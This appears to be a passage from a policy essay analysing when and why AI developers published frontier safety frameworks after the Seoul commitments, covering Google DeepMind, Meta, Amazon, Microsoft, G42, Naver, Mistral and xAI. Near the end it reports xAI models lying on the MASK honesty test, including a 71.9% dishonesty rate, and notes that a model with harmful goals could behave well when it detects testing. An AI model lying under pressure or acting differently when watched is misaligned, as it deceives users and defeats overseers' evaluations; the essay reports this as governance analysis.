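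The framework, published months after the October sketch, set more exact thresholds but was weaker in one respect, since it was less definite about the consequences of reaching them. Under the sketch, safeguards would apply by default until a committee relaxed them. Under the published version, Google DeepMind would draw up a response plan once a model had triggered the warning tests.

The summit probably determined the publication date. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported that the company would discuss the framework in Seoul the following week. A forum post from the time, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, expressed hope that the company had been rushing to publish before the summit and would soon release something stronger. Google DeepMind thought existing models did not yet pose the risks and did not plan to finish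 implementing the framework until the next year, so it had no obvious technical reason to publish in May. Albergotti also noted that California politicians were considering a bill that would require developers to assess a model's dangers before training it, but the bill did not require a release that week.

The summit is much less likely to have caused Google DeepMind to write a framework at all. Albergotti reported that the company had been working on early-warning tests for more than a year, and its researchers had led the paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks* in May 2023, four months before Donelan's request. When Google signed the Seoul commitments, it had already published the kind of framework it was committing to publish.

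The British request may have mattered more than the summit. Google DeepMind wrote the October sketch, the earliest public outline of its framework, because a minister had asked. It also described the framework as a first attempt to put "Responsible Capability Scaling" into practice. That was the British government's phrase, while METR and Anthropic spoke of responsible scaling policies, though Google DeepMind may have used it out of courtesy to the host of the previous summit. The company had the research before the minister asked, but it is unknown whether it had also decided to turn that research into a public policy.

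### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A dispute in 2025 shows more directly what happens when critics press a company that has signed the Seoul commitments. On 25 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model without publishing a report on its safety tests. Two weeks later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) described this as an apparent breach of the company's promises. Google did not answer when the magazine asked whether the British or American government's AI testing institute had examined the model. It had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

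Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release, and one AI governance expert called it "meager". A longer report seems to have followed in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The group's volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask them to sign. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories, including a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They accused the company of breaking the eighth Seoul commitment, which requires signatories to explain what part outsiders play in their safety process. They wanted Google DeepMind to:

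- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever label the company gives it;
- publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models;
- say which governments and independent testers examined each model, and exactly when.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It said its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This answered the question the company had left open in April. But the complaint was partly about the timing of the test. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, a forum post about the letter, cites TIME's finding that the institute had no access to the model before its release.

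The statement that Nolan quotes includes no definition of deployment and no timetable. Google DeepMind (2025) partly met the demand for names in December, when it listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among its outside testers in a post about its partnership with the institute. But a company announcing a partnership has its own reasons to mention its partners, so the letter may not have influenced the disclosure.

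The model card and the longer report both came before the letter, so the letter cannot have prompted them. The press coverage in April is a more plausible cause, at least for the model card, which appeared about a week after Fortune's article. But Google may only have been following its own schedule. In May it said that a fuller report would accompany the final version of the model. The only concession that clearly followed the letter was a sentence confirming that the government institute had tested the model, which required very little of Google.

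The dispute also helps explain how companies become exposed. Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. But PauseAI's British branch wrote to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The letter's signatories could also point to a specific promise by Google, which they could not have done with a company that had never signed. A company that foresees this has a reason not to sign, or to keep its promises vague, so public pressure can discourage the commitments it is supposed to produce.

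### Political pressure on Meta

Few technology companies had faced more hostility from politicians than Meta, and in 2023 some of it concerned Meta's AI models. In February the company released a language model called LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online. On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They criticised the company for releasing the model with so few protections and asked how it had assessed the risks.

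Meta did not become more cautious about releasing weights. Six weeks after the letter, it published those of Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, including commercially. It made the White House commitments the same week and sent representatives to Bletchley in November. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists it among the companies at a session on testing there. Meta also published a set of cybersecurity benchmarks for language models. According to a news report on the benchmarks, *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models*, the White House worried that people would misuse open models like Llama 2. Meta was willing to publish technical tools, which did not limit what it could release.

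Some politicians also took Meta's side. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, argued that the summit's focus on human extinction was misguided and would lead to rules that harmed open-source software. He and about 150 others signed a statement defending open AI, and OpenUK (2023) names the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, as a supporter of their position. Meta could therefore reasonably believe that governments were still undecided about open models.

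Its answer to Donelan reflects this confidence. In the section on capability scaling, Meta (2023) described its past work on responsible AI and said the White House commitments struck a reasonable balance between present concerns and future risks. It gave no thresholds or conditions for stopping. It repeated the same sentence about why it had joined those commitments in four sections. The company had tested whether Llama 2 could help people make weapons, and reported that it had dealt with the findings, which it called "marginal".

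Meta tested for severe risks before it had a framework. In April 2024, while training a model with 400 billion parameters, Meta said it would run safety evaluations before deciding whether and how to release the weights. It released them in July, two months after signing the Seoul commitments. Outsiders had no published threshold to judge that decision against.

### Meta's first framework and the cost of open weights

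Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and linked it to the Seoul commitments in the opening sentence. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* commended the company for keeping its promise but pointed out that the promise meant Meta was not entirely free to choose whether to publish. TechCrunch's *Meta says it may stop development of AI systems* suggested another motive, which was to respond to criticism of Meta's open releases.

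Meta (2025) set its thresholds by starting from six catastrophic outcomes, whereas most other developers start from what a model can do. Three of the outcomes involved cyberattacks or fraud, and three involved chemical or biological weapons. For each, Meta described threat scenarios, meaning the steps an attacker would have to complete. An outcome qualified only if it was plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or irreversible. The Center for AI Policy criticised the framework for covering only misuse and leaving out dangers from AI agents acting on their own.

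A model reaches Meta's critical level, at which the company stops development, if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. Meta defines this to mean that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If a competitor has already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model might therefore never reach the critical level. Even after a model reaches it, Meta first checks whether other obstacles would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds some, it can add them to the framework as new scenarios and move the model down to high risk. The forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* also describes the cyberattack thresholds as very high.

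Meta had a stronger commercial reason than its competitors to set the bar high. If a model has a dangerous capability, OpenAI or Google can add filters, monitor users and ban some of them while still selling access. If the filters fail, the company can withdraw the model. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this for copies people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards trained into the model. In the paper that reviewers used to score the October answers, the British government similarly said that developers of open models usually have less oversight of how people use them, which makes many methods for preventing misuse unavailable.

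Reaching a threshold mostly means extra work before release for a closed developer, but for Meta it could mean giving up the open release altogether. Meta promised not to release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk to moderate, and many of the measures that would do that for a chatbot on Meta's own servers no longer work once the weights are published. Any threshold that Meta's models might reach therefore threatened its strategy of giving models away.

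This explains the content of Meta's framework better than its date. A company can publish thresholds that its models are years from reaching, and such a document barely constrains the company until they do. Meta could have done that in 2023. Its leaders may have feared that publishing any threshold, however remote, would mean conceding that some models are too dangerous to release openly, while governments were still deciding whether to restrict such releases. If so, political attention to open models gave Meta a reason to delay.

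### The two companies and the predictions

Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic, and Meta almost seventeen months after. Google and Meta were far larger and better known than Anthropic, and politicians had been summoning their executives for years. If exposure alone decided the order, Google DeepMind and Meta should have been among the first. According to METR's list, Magic and Naver also published before Meta, though almost no Western politician had shown interest in either.

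Google's delay is easier to reconcile with the pressure explanation than Meta's. A large company needs more people to approve a safety framework, and Google was preparing one within weeks of Donelan's request. Meta had still not produced one after a senators' letter, a set of White House commitments, a minister's request and a summit.

The two cases fit the prediction about timing much better. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, and Meta published its own a week before the next summit. Google DeepMind (2025) dates the second version of its framework to the day after Meta's came out. Meta's behaviour before and after Seoul suggests that pressure works better when it is specific and sets a deadline. Before Seoul, the senators had asked for explanations and Donelan had asked for existing policies, which a company could provide in a letter. At Seoul, governments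 obtained a promise to publish a particular kind of document by a particular date, and Meta met the deadline.

Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor Meta's was especially comprehensive. SaferAI later scored the two almost equally, and well below Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so greater exposure had not led Google DeepMind and Meta to promise more.

A supporter of the pressure explanation could reply that politicians mostly pressed Meta about other issues, such as children's safety, privacy and election interference. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Zuckerberg apologised to the families of children who had been harmed online. Even the letter about LLaMA focused on spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and a policy on biological weapons would have been a strange response to those concerns. On this view, Meta was highly exposed overall but only moderately exposed on the subject that safety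 frameworks address.

This explanation is fairly convincing. It fits what Meta published in 2023, which was mainly guides for developers and descriptions of its models, along with tools for testing their cybersecurity. It would also explain why a company so used to criticism didn't treat a framework as urgent.

But the reply doesn't explain Meta's response to Donelan's request. She asked Meta the same question about dangerous capabilities that she asked OpenAI, and Meta had no policy and took another fifteen months to write one. Meta was also willing to disappoint governments on frontier AI specifically, as it did in July 2025 when it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice. The reply also needs separate evidence of what the pressure was about. If a company's lateness is the only evidence that it faced the wrong kind of scrutiny, the same explanation would fit any late adopter.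 A fairer test would sort the hearings, letters and news stories about each company by topic before looking at when the company published its framework.

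## Amazon, Microsoft, G42, Mistral and the February 2025 deadline

Meta was one of about five companies that published a first safety framework in the days before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Every company that had signed the Seoul commitments had the same deadline. Most of the comparisons so far have been between individual companies, which differ in many ways that have to be allowed for. The shared deadline makes it possible to compare what many companies did just before it with what they did in the months on either side.

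### Who had published by the deadline

Some of the dates are inferred. Amazon's framework is undated, but its file name includes "2-7-final-2-9", so the company presumably finished it on 9 February. Microsoft and Cohere give only the month, but METR's list, which seems to follow the order of publication, puts both between G42 and Amazon. The last column of the table shows how many of nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, METR found in each framework in March 2025.

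| Signatory | First public release | Relation to the deadline | Elements out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Before Seoul | 9 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Before Seoul | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Before Seoul | 9 |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | Months early | 5 |
| Magic | Mid-2024 | Months early | 7 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Final two weeks | 8 |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Final two weeks | 9 |
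| Cohere | February 2025 | Probably final two weeks | 3 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Probably final two weeks | 9 |
| Amazon | About 9 February 2025 | Final two weeks | 8 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Around the deadline | 5 |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | Around the deadline or just after | 3 |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents that METR does not count | No framework | – |
| Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax | None by December 2025 | No framework | – |

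Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax joined after the Seoul summit. Of the sixteen original signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so the promise to publish one required nothing new of them. Only about half of the other thirteen went on to produce one. Naver published within a month, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published just before the deadline, and xAI issued a draft. The remaining six published nothing that METR counts.

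IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. In March 2025, METR described both as similar documents written in response to the Seoul commitments, but did not include them in its count of twelve.

Inflection AI had a better excuse than most. It signed in the first round, but Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024, and by the Seoul summit it was no longer trying to build the most capable models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi that makes the Falcon models, had gone through no similar upheaval.

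### What the bunching shows

Seven companies published their first frameworks in the 265 days between the Seoul and Paris summits. If METR's order is right about Cohere and Microsoft, at least five of the seven did so in the last two weeks. Had each company picked its day at random, this would happen less than once in 100,000 times, so chance does not explain the clustering.

Fixed differences between the companies cannot explain the timing either, because traits such as Amazon's size and G42's distance from Washington had not changed since November. The deadline is by far the most likely explanation.

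Outside organisations were also working towards the February 2025 deadline. METR commented on Amazon's draft and helped with G42's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) on 7 February, too late to be much use to companies still writing their frameworks. The brief calls setting thresholds a challenging task because the risks were still poorly understood.

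American politics had meanwhile turned against AI safety. On 20 January Donald Trump returned to the White House and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon still published their frameworks within three weeks. The frameworks must have been nearly finished when Trump took office, so their publication is weak evidence about what companies do when pressure falls. It does suggest that companies can keep a specific promise, at least for a few weeks, after the politics that produced it have changed.

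Adoption stopped after the deadline. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December. If the signatories without frameworks had only been late, some should have published one in the spring or summer. Companies that missed the deadline seem to have felt little need to catch up.

The bunching of publication dates can't show whether the companies would have published without a deadline. The deadline may even have delayed adoption, if Amazon or Microsoft had a document ready in the autumn of 2024 and held it for the summit.

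It is also unclear whether public pressure produced Amazon's promise. Two governments asked for it, and a prominent American company that refused would have stood out. But agreeing was easy in May 2024, because the commitments carried no penalty and nothing was due for nine months. Amazon said it was "proud to endorse" the commitments and that they were in many ways the culmination of a multi-year effort, as AWSInsider (2024) reported. A company would have put out a statement like that whether it signed willingly or reluctantly.

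A promise to publish by a certain date is also weak evidence of a framework's quality. The last-minute frameworks were not obviously worse than the earlier ones. On SaferAI's scores, the five from the final two weeks average 18%, compared with 22% for the five before them. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the earlier average falls to 14%. But Stelling and colleagues, who did the scoring, found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word.

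### The Midas Project's grades

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, used its Seoul Commitment Tracker to grade the sixteen original signatories on how far they had publicly fulfilled each component of the commitments by 10 February. This was a stricter test than checking whether they had published something.

By the group's count, ten of the sixteen had fallen short on at least one component, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B−. The group found risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, even OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited several companies with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

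METR also lists no framework for six of the original signatories, so the Fs probably went to those companies. Of the rest, four would then have published a framework or draft without fulfilling everything they had signed, and six would have fulfilled it, at least on paper. The letter grades are more debatable. The tracker's maker called them one opinionated take and asked readers not to take them too seriously.

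No company seems to have replied publicly to the tracker, and the signatories without a framework had still not written one by December 2025. As far as is publicly known, the main penalty for missing the deadline was a bad grade from a non-profit, which may be why so few of the companies that missed it caught up later.

### Amazon

Amazon had a low profile in the debate about dangerous AI, despite being one of the largest technology companies. In May 2023 the White House invited the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to a meeting on AI, but not Amazon's. American politicians mostly criticised Amazon over competition and working conditions. It still took part whenever governments organised something. It signed the White House commitments in the first round in July 2023, replied to the British technology secretary that October without presenting a safety framework, and signed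 the Seoul commitments.

Amazon also had a close view of another company's safety policy. In September 2023, six days after Anthropic published its policy, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. It still took more than sixteen months to publish a framework of its own. It may have taken that long partly because it had less to regulate, since its own models attracted little notice before it launched the Nova family in December 2024.

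The framework sets three thresholds:

- In weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it gives a non-expert the interactive, expert-level instruction needed to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- In cyberattacks, it crosses the threshold if someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking could use it to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
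- In AI research, it has to be able to replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

The third threshold is very high. A model that did 90% of a laboratory's research and made the whole process several times faster would still fall below it, because people would be doing the remaining 10%.

Before releasing a frontier model, Amazon tests its maximum capabilities using standard benchmarks, expert attackers and uplift studies, which compare how well people carry out a task with and without the model. If the model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards and tests them. The results go to the executive in charge of the development team, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, and senior leaders decide whether to launch.

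Amazon will not release such a model to the public until the safeguards work, but it does not promise to stop developing the model or to keep its own staff from using it. The framework's first paragraph cites the Seoul commitments, whose signatories agreed that in the extreme case they would not develop such a model at all. A commitment to stop development is the only one of METR's nine elements that Amazon lacks.

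Much of the document describes security at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. A long appendix covers background checks on employees, access to data centres and the separation of duties between engineering teams. Amazon mentions that its customers include governments, healthcare organisations and financial firms. A safety framework is partly sales material for a company that rents computers to such customers, and this probably influenced what Amazon chose to write about. The sales motive doesn't explain why Amazon published the framework when it did, because it had been selling to these customers for years.

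Whatever its motive, Amazon has since used the framework to evaluate two models, Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite, in the three risk areas, and has published the evaluations. That counts against the most cynical reading, that the company wrote the framework only to have a document for the summit and then ignored it.

### Microsoft

Microsoft was more explicit than any other company about where its framework came from. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) "has its genesis in" the Seoul commitments, according to the opening paragraph. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had welcomed the commitments at the time as "an important acknowledgement" of what safety frameworks must do (Redmond Channel Partner, 2024).

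Companies often credit governments out of politeness, but the credit is believable here because Microsoft could have written a framework earlier. In October 2023 it referred the British government to OpenAI's planned policy, which OpenAI published two months later. Microsoft's framework has the same four risk levels and condition for release as that policy, applied to weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy.

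Microsoft's main addition is a less intensive first stage, which screens its most advanced models with general tests of reasoning, planning and software engineering. It investigates dangerous abilities in depth only in the models that do unusually well. It also screens any model whose initial training takes more than 10^26 calculations. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until it can. Like Meta, it considers how much danger a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible.

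Microsoft could probably have published a similar framework in early 2024 by working from OpenAI's policy. It relied mostly on OpenAI's models then, which made a framework of its own less urgent. The Seoul promise gave it a reason to write one anyway and a deadline of February 2025. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), an updated version, came out a year after the first.

### G42 and Naver

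The Western press paid little attention to how G42 or Naver planned to handle catastrophic risks from AI. Yet both companies published frameworks, and Naver did so more than seven months before Meta. They seem to fit the first prediction, that companies under more pressure adopt earlier, worse than any other company, but each had other reasons to publish.

G42 (2025) announced its framework on 6 February and tied it to the commitments it had signed at Seoul. The framework covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, with four levels of safeguards for deployment and four for security. According to G42's website, the lowest security level allows open release of a model, while the third requires encryption and several people's consent for access.

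*Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework* (Cabral, 2025), an article in an Emirati newspaper, reported that the company had set up a governance board under its chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, and promised public reports and outside audits. G42 also gave itself six months to establish basic security protocols and a year to put the framework into operation, so much of what it published in time for the summit was a plan.

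G42 needed the American government's trust more than most signatories did, because its data centres depend on advanced American chips that it could import only under licences from Washington. Members of Congress had been asking about the company's links to China, and G42 said it was removing Chinese equipment. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, backed by security assurances to the American and Emirati governments, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. On 13 January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule capping chip exports to most countries, including the United Arab Emirates.

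A framework that promised to protect model weights from theft would have been useful to G42 as it sought chips. The January rule came too late to explain why G42 began writing the framework, but the licences and the Microsoft deal came early enough that they could. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, because G42 has never publicly said that it wrote the framework to get chips.

Like G42, the Technology Innovation Institute is in Abu Dhabi and signed the same commitments on the same day, and the Western press ignored its safety policies too. But it had no Microsoft investment, and it published no framework. One pair of organisations can't prove much, though this pair fits the commercial explanation better than one based on Western attention or on what the Emirati government wanted. If American officials did influence G42, they did it by controlling something the company needed,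 which is much more powerful than public pressure.

Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine and has its own language model, HyperCLOVA X. It announced its framework on 17 June 2024, 27 days after the summit in Seoul, though a 2026 press report says it unveiled the framework at the summit. Either way, Naver had probably started writing it before signing the promise, so the promise alone is unlikely to explain why the framework exists. The company may have wanted one to present while foreign ministers and its own government were gathered in its home country.

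Naver's framework covers two risks: misuse, and losing control of AI to the point of "severe disempowerment of the human species". Naver assesses its most capable systems every three months, and again if their capabilities grow more than sixfold. Those intervals look borrowed from Google DeepMind, which had published similar ones a month earlier. For misuse, Naver sorts systems by purpose and by how many safeguards they need. For example, it would give only qualified users access to a system for developing biochemical materials. It would hold back any system that needed extensive safeguards until it had reduced the risk. An English version, NAVER (2024), followed on 7 August.

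Naver was also open about its commercial interest. It sells what it calls sovereign AI, models built around a particular country's language and culture, and it hoped to develop them with governments and companies abroad. Its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, argued that local understanding makes AI safer as well as better. The Asia Business Daily linked safety to the global market in its headline, *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI*, and called the framework the first of its kind in South Korea.

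Being based in the host country can't fully explain why Naver published a framework, because Samsung is also South Korean, signed the same commitments, and produced only the document about AI on its devices. Naver was selling language models to foreign governments, while Samsung was mainly selling phones and chips. As with the two organisations in Abu Dhabi, the company that published a framework was the one whose customers or suppliers had more reason to want one.

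In July 2026, Naver released a second version of its safety framework, which shifts the focus from model capabilities to the services people use, such as search and shopping. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reported that the change reflected Naver's product strategy and new Korean legislation on AI. Naver calls the 2024 version a "beta" in the new document.

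### Mistral

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the hardest case for the pressure explanation. It signed at Seoul, the deadline fell at a summit in its own city, and it was the best-known AI developer in Europe, yet it published no safety framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies, gave it an F for safety frameworks and told it to publish one. The institute's reviewers complained that its leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI. Coverage of the index, such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), noted that one company each from the United States, China and Europe had received a failing grade.

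Some of the scrutiny was about the dangers that safety frameworks address. In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's models had explained how to modify the nerve agent VX to last longer, and were far more likely than comparable models to produce material about child sexual exploitation. Enkrypt sells protection against such failures, so it had an interest in finding them. But Euronews, a major European broadcaster, covered the report in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* (2025), and Mistral did not publish a framework afterward.

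Mistral also got plenty of attention from politicians, most of it friendly. The French government was a customer, and many people in France saw the company as the country's answer to OpenAI. During the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act in late 2023, France argued against strict rules for developers like Mistral. Counting hearings and headlines would overstate the pressure on the company, because the government with the most influence over it wanted it to grow. It would also overstate the pressure on Meta, whose critics were mostly worried about other subjects. The amount of attention a company gets is therefore a poor measure of how hard anyone is pushing it to write a framework.

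Mistral now has a much weaker case for arguing that the Seoul commitments, which cover only frontier models, do not yet apply to it. Its earlier models were some way behind the frontier, but on 6 October 2026 it announced Large 4, its most capable model to date, and said the model ranked among the top five in the world on an independent test of finding and fixing security flaws in software. The model will do work that other companies' models refuse, such as reproducing a real vulnerability, which Mistral presented as an advantage for defenders. Mistral spent the following weeks testing the model with security firms, selected partners and state authorities. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported the release on 29 October.

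Mistral therefore pays some attention to the risks and involves governments, though privately. This may suit a company on good terms with its own state better than publishing a list of thresholds would. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American discussion of AI safety "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", and that Mistral had no plans to slow down. Mensch also said that companies need ways to contain AI agents, and that Mistral supplies its customers with monitoring for them.

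Mistral does not appear to have published a framework since the July index. Under its own rules, Amazon could not release a model that let a moderately skilled attacker automatically find and exploit new vulnerabilities until safeguards had dealt with the danger. Mistral may apply a similar rule internally, but it has not made one public, and nobody can recall the weights it released for Large 4.

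## xAI, whose founder warned of AI risk

Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and has campaigned for stricter regulation (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Journalists follow almost everything he does. xAI did not join the White House commitments, but it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024.

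Anthropic had founders who worried about AI, and Meta had faced years of hostile attention from politicians. xAI had both a worried founder and heavy press scrutiny, so if either founders' concern or public pressure drives adoption, it should have published an early and demanding framework. Instead it was one of the last of the twelve companies to publish, and its SaferAI score of 16% is below the median. Because both explanations predicted the same outcome, xAI's case doesn't help determine which matters more, but it does suggest that the two together are not enough to produce such a framework.

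### The draft and the missed deadline

The file name of xAI's first draft contains the date 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The draft (xAI, 2025) covered malicious use and loss of control, and focused on attacks that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It applied only to future models "not currently in development", which exempted Grok 3, released a week later, and arguably Grok 4.

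Most of the thresholds were blanks with a suggested number beside them. The limit was "X% (e.g. 30%)" on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a test of practical laboratory skills in virology. xAI probably meant these as limits on what a model will do once its safeguards make it refuse dangerous questions, rather than on what a competitive model is able to do, because the best existing models already scored about 35% on both tests. The draft also calls safeguards adequate only if Grok's scores stay within the thresholds.

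xAI's draft counts as adoption because it was a first public release, and METR's *Common Elements* (2025) links to it as one of twelve company policies. A stricter reader could date xAI's adoption to August 2025, when it first committed to numbers. Gallagher takes roughly this view in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describing the draft as largely placeholders and the August version as six months late.

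xAI also missed its own deadline. The February draft promised an update within three months. Ten days later, xAI (2025) issued a nearly identical second draft, which repeated the promise and added an exemption for dangerous information that anyone could easily find online. Even counting from the second draft, the update was due by 20 May. The Midas Project pointed out that month that xAI had missed its date, but the company did not publish the final version until 20 August.

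### Grok 4 and the criticism of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok began praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler" on X, the social network that xAI had bought in March. Musk launched Grok 4 the next day. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) noted that he and his team did not mention the episode in an hour-long demonstration. xAI apologised and, in an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), blamed several instructions it had given the chatbot, including one not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

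Most of that coverage was about hate speech, which safety frameworks mostly don't address. But within days, critics were also asking about dangerous capabilities. Willison (2025) noticed at the launch that Grok 4 had no model card, and xAI had not published safety tests for earlier versions either. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He wrote that he had hesitated to comment on a competitor, "but it's not about competition" (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*). Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered whether xAI's test results would have required additional safeguards.

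Barak and Marks worked for companies that benefit when a competitor looks careless, but their main complaint, that xAI had not published a safety report, was easy to check. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether a report existed.

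Whether xAI broke a promise depends on which promise is meant. The February draft only lists sharing test results with "relevant audiences" "upon new major releases" among the things that xAI "may publish". The Seoul commitments are firmer about public reporting, and xAI had published no such report on its most capable model.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out on 20 August, six weeks after the model and on the same day as the final framework. The first version of the card described tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had found that Grok 4 without safeguards could plausibly help a non-expert create a chemical or biological weapon, much like other frontier models. xAI deleted this passage within two days without announcing the change or updating the date on the card. The text survives in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post by AI Lab Watch, the watchdog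 run by Zach Stein-Perlman.

A model with the abilities described in the deleted passage does need safeguards, which largely answers Marks's question. AI Lab Watch reports that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it came out in July. In late August, after xAI said it had put protections in place, the model still complied when asked directly how to make the nerve agent sarin, though it refused about a week later.

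### What changed between the draft and the final version

| | Drafts, February 2025 | Final version, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models not yet in development | xAI's models generally, including current ones |
| Biology and chemistry | Example limits on four tests | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
| Cyberattacks | Example limits on two tests | No threshold |
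| Honesty | Example limit of 50% lying | Model lies in fewer than half of tests |
| Seeking power or resisting correction | Example limits on four measures | No threshold |
| Attempts to break the safeguards | Inside and outside teams "will" try | Continual testing, with no promise of outside teams |
| A running system that makes a catastrophe much more likely | xAI "would" shut it down temporarily | xAI "may" shut it down temporarily |

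The final version of xAI's framework is better than the draft in some respects. It applies to models people were already using and fills in two of the limits the draft had left blank (xAI, 2025). It also lists the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon where xAI's filters should block help, such as getting around controls on restricted supplies. Stelling and colleagues rate this account among the most detailed of any company's.

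xAI also weakened the framework by replacing "would" with "may" in all four steps of its emergency plan and dropping the promise about outside teams. Stelling and colleagues give the xAI and Cohere frameworks the lowest score, 10%, for explaining how the company decides to release a model. They give xAI zero for reporting risks to senior management and the board.

The removal of the cyber threshold is the most suspicious change. According to AI Lab Watch, Grok 4's results on hacking tests were well above the example limits in the draft. This didn't clearly violate the draft, because the limits were only examples and may have applied to a model with safeguards on. But xAI dropped them the same day it published results exceeding them. The company says independent testers found its models less capable than a human professional at realistic attacks, so it could rely on training them to refuse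 criminal requests. That might justify raising the threshold, but it doesn't explain removing it.

xAI's one threshold for loss of control depends on a test called MASK, which checks whether a model lies when someone pushes it to. In one example, the tester asks the model whether living woolly mammoths can be found at San Diego Zoo. The tester then gives it the role of a marketing assistant for the zoo and has a tourist ask the same thing. If the answers differ, the model has lied. Staying under 50% does not mean that a model is honest most of the time, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, was honest in 14% and was evasive or unclear in the rest.

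A low score would also be weak evidence about the danger the threshold is supposed to address. MASK measures whether a model will lie to please the person instructing it. A model with harmful goals of its own could behave well on the test, especially if it detected that it was being tested.

xAI soon exceeded even this limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days after the framework, and gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and that people would use it for coding, not as a general assistant. AI Lab Watch pointed out that the threshold has no exception for coding models, and Gallagher argued that losing control is a bigger worry with a model that acts by itself. xAI could have cited the framework's last section, under which a release may go ahead if its expected benefits outweigh the risks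 found by a particular test. That clause is broad enough to excuse almost any breach.

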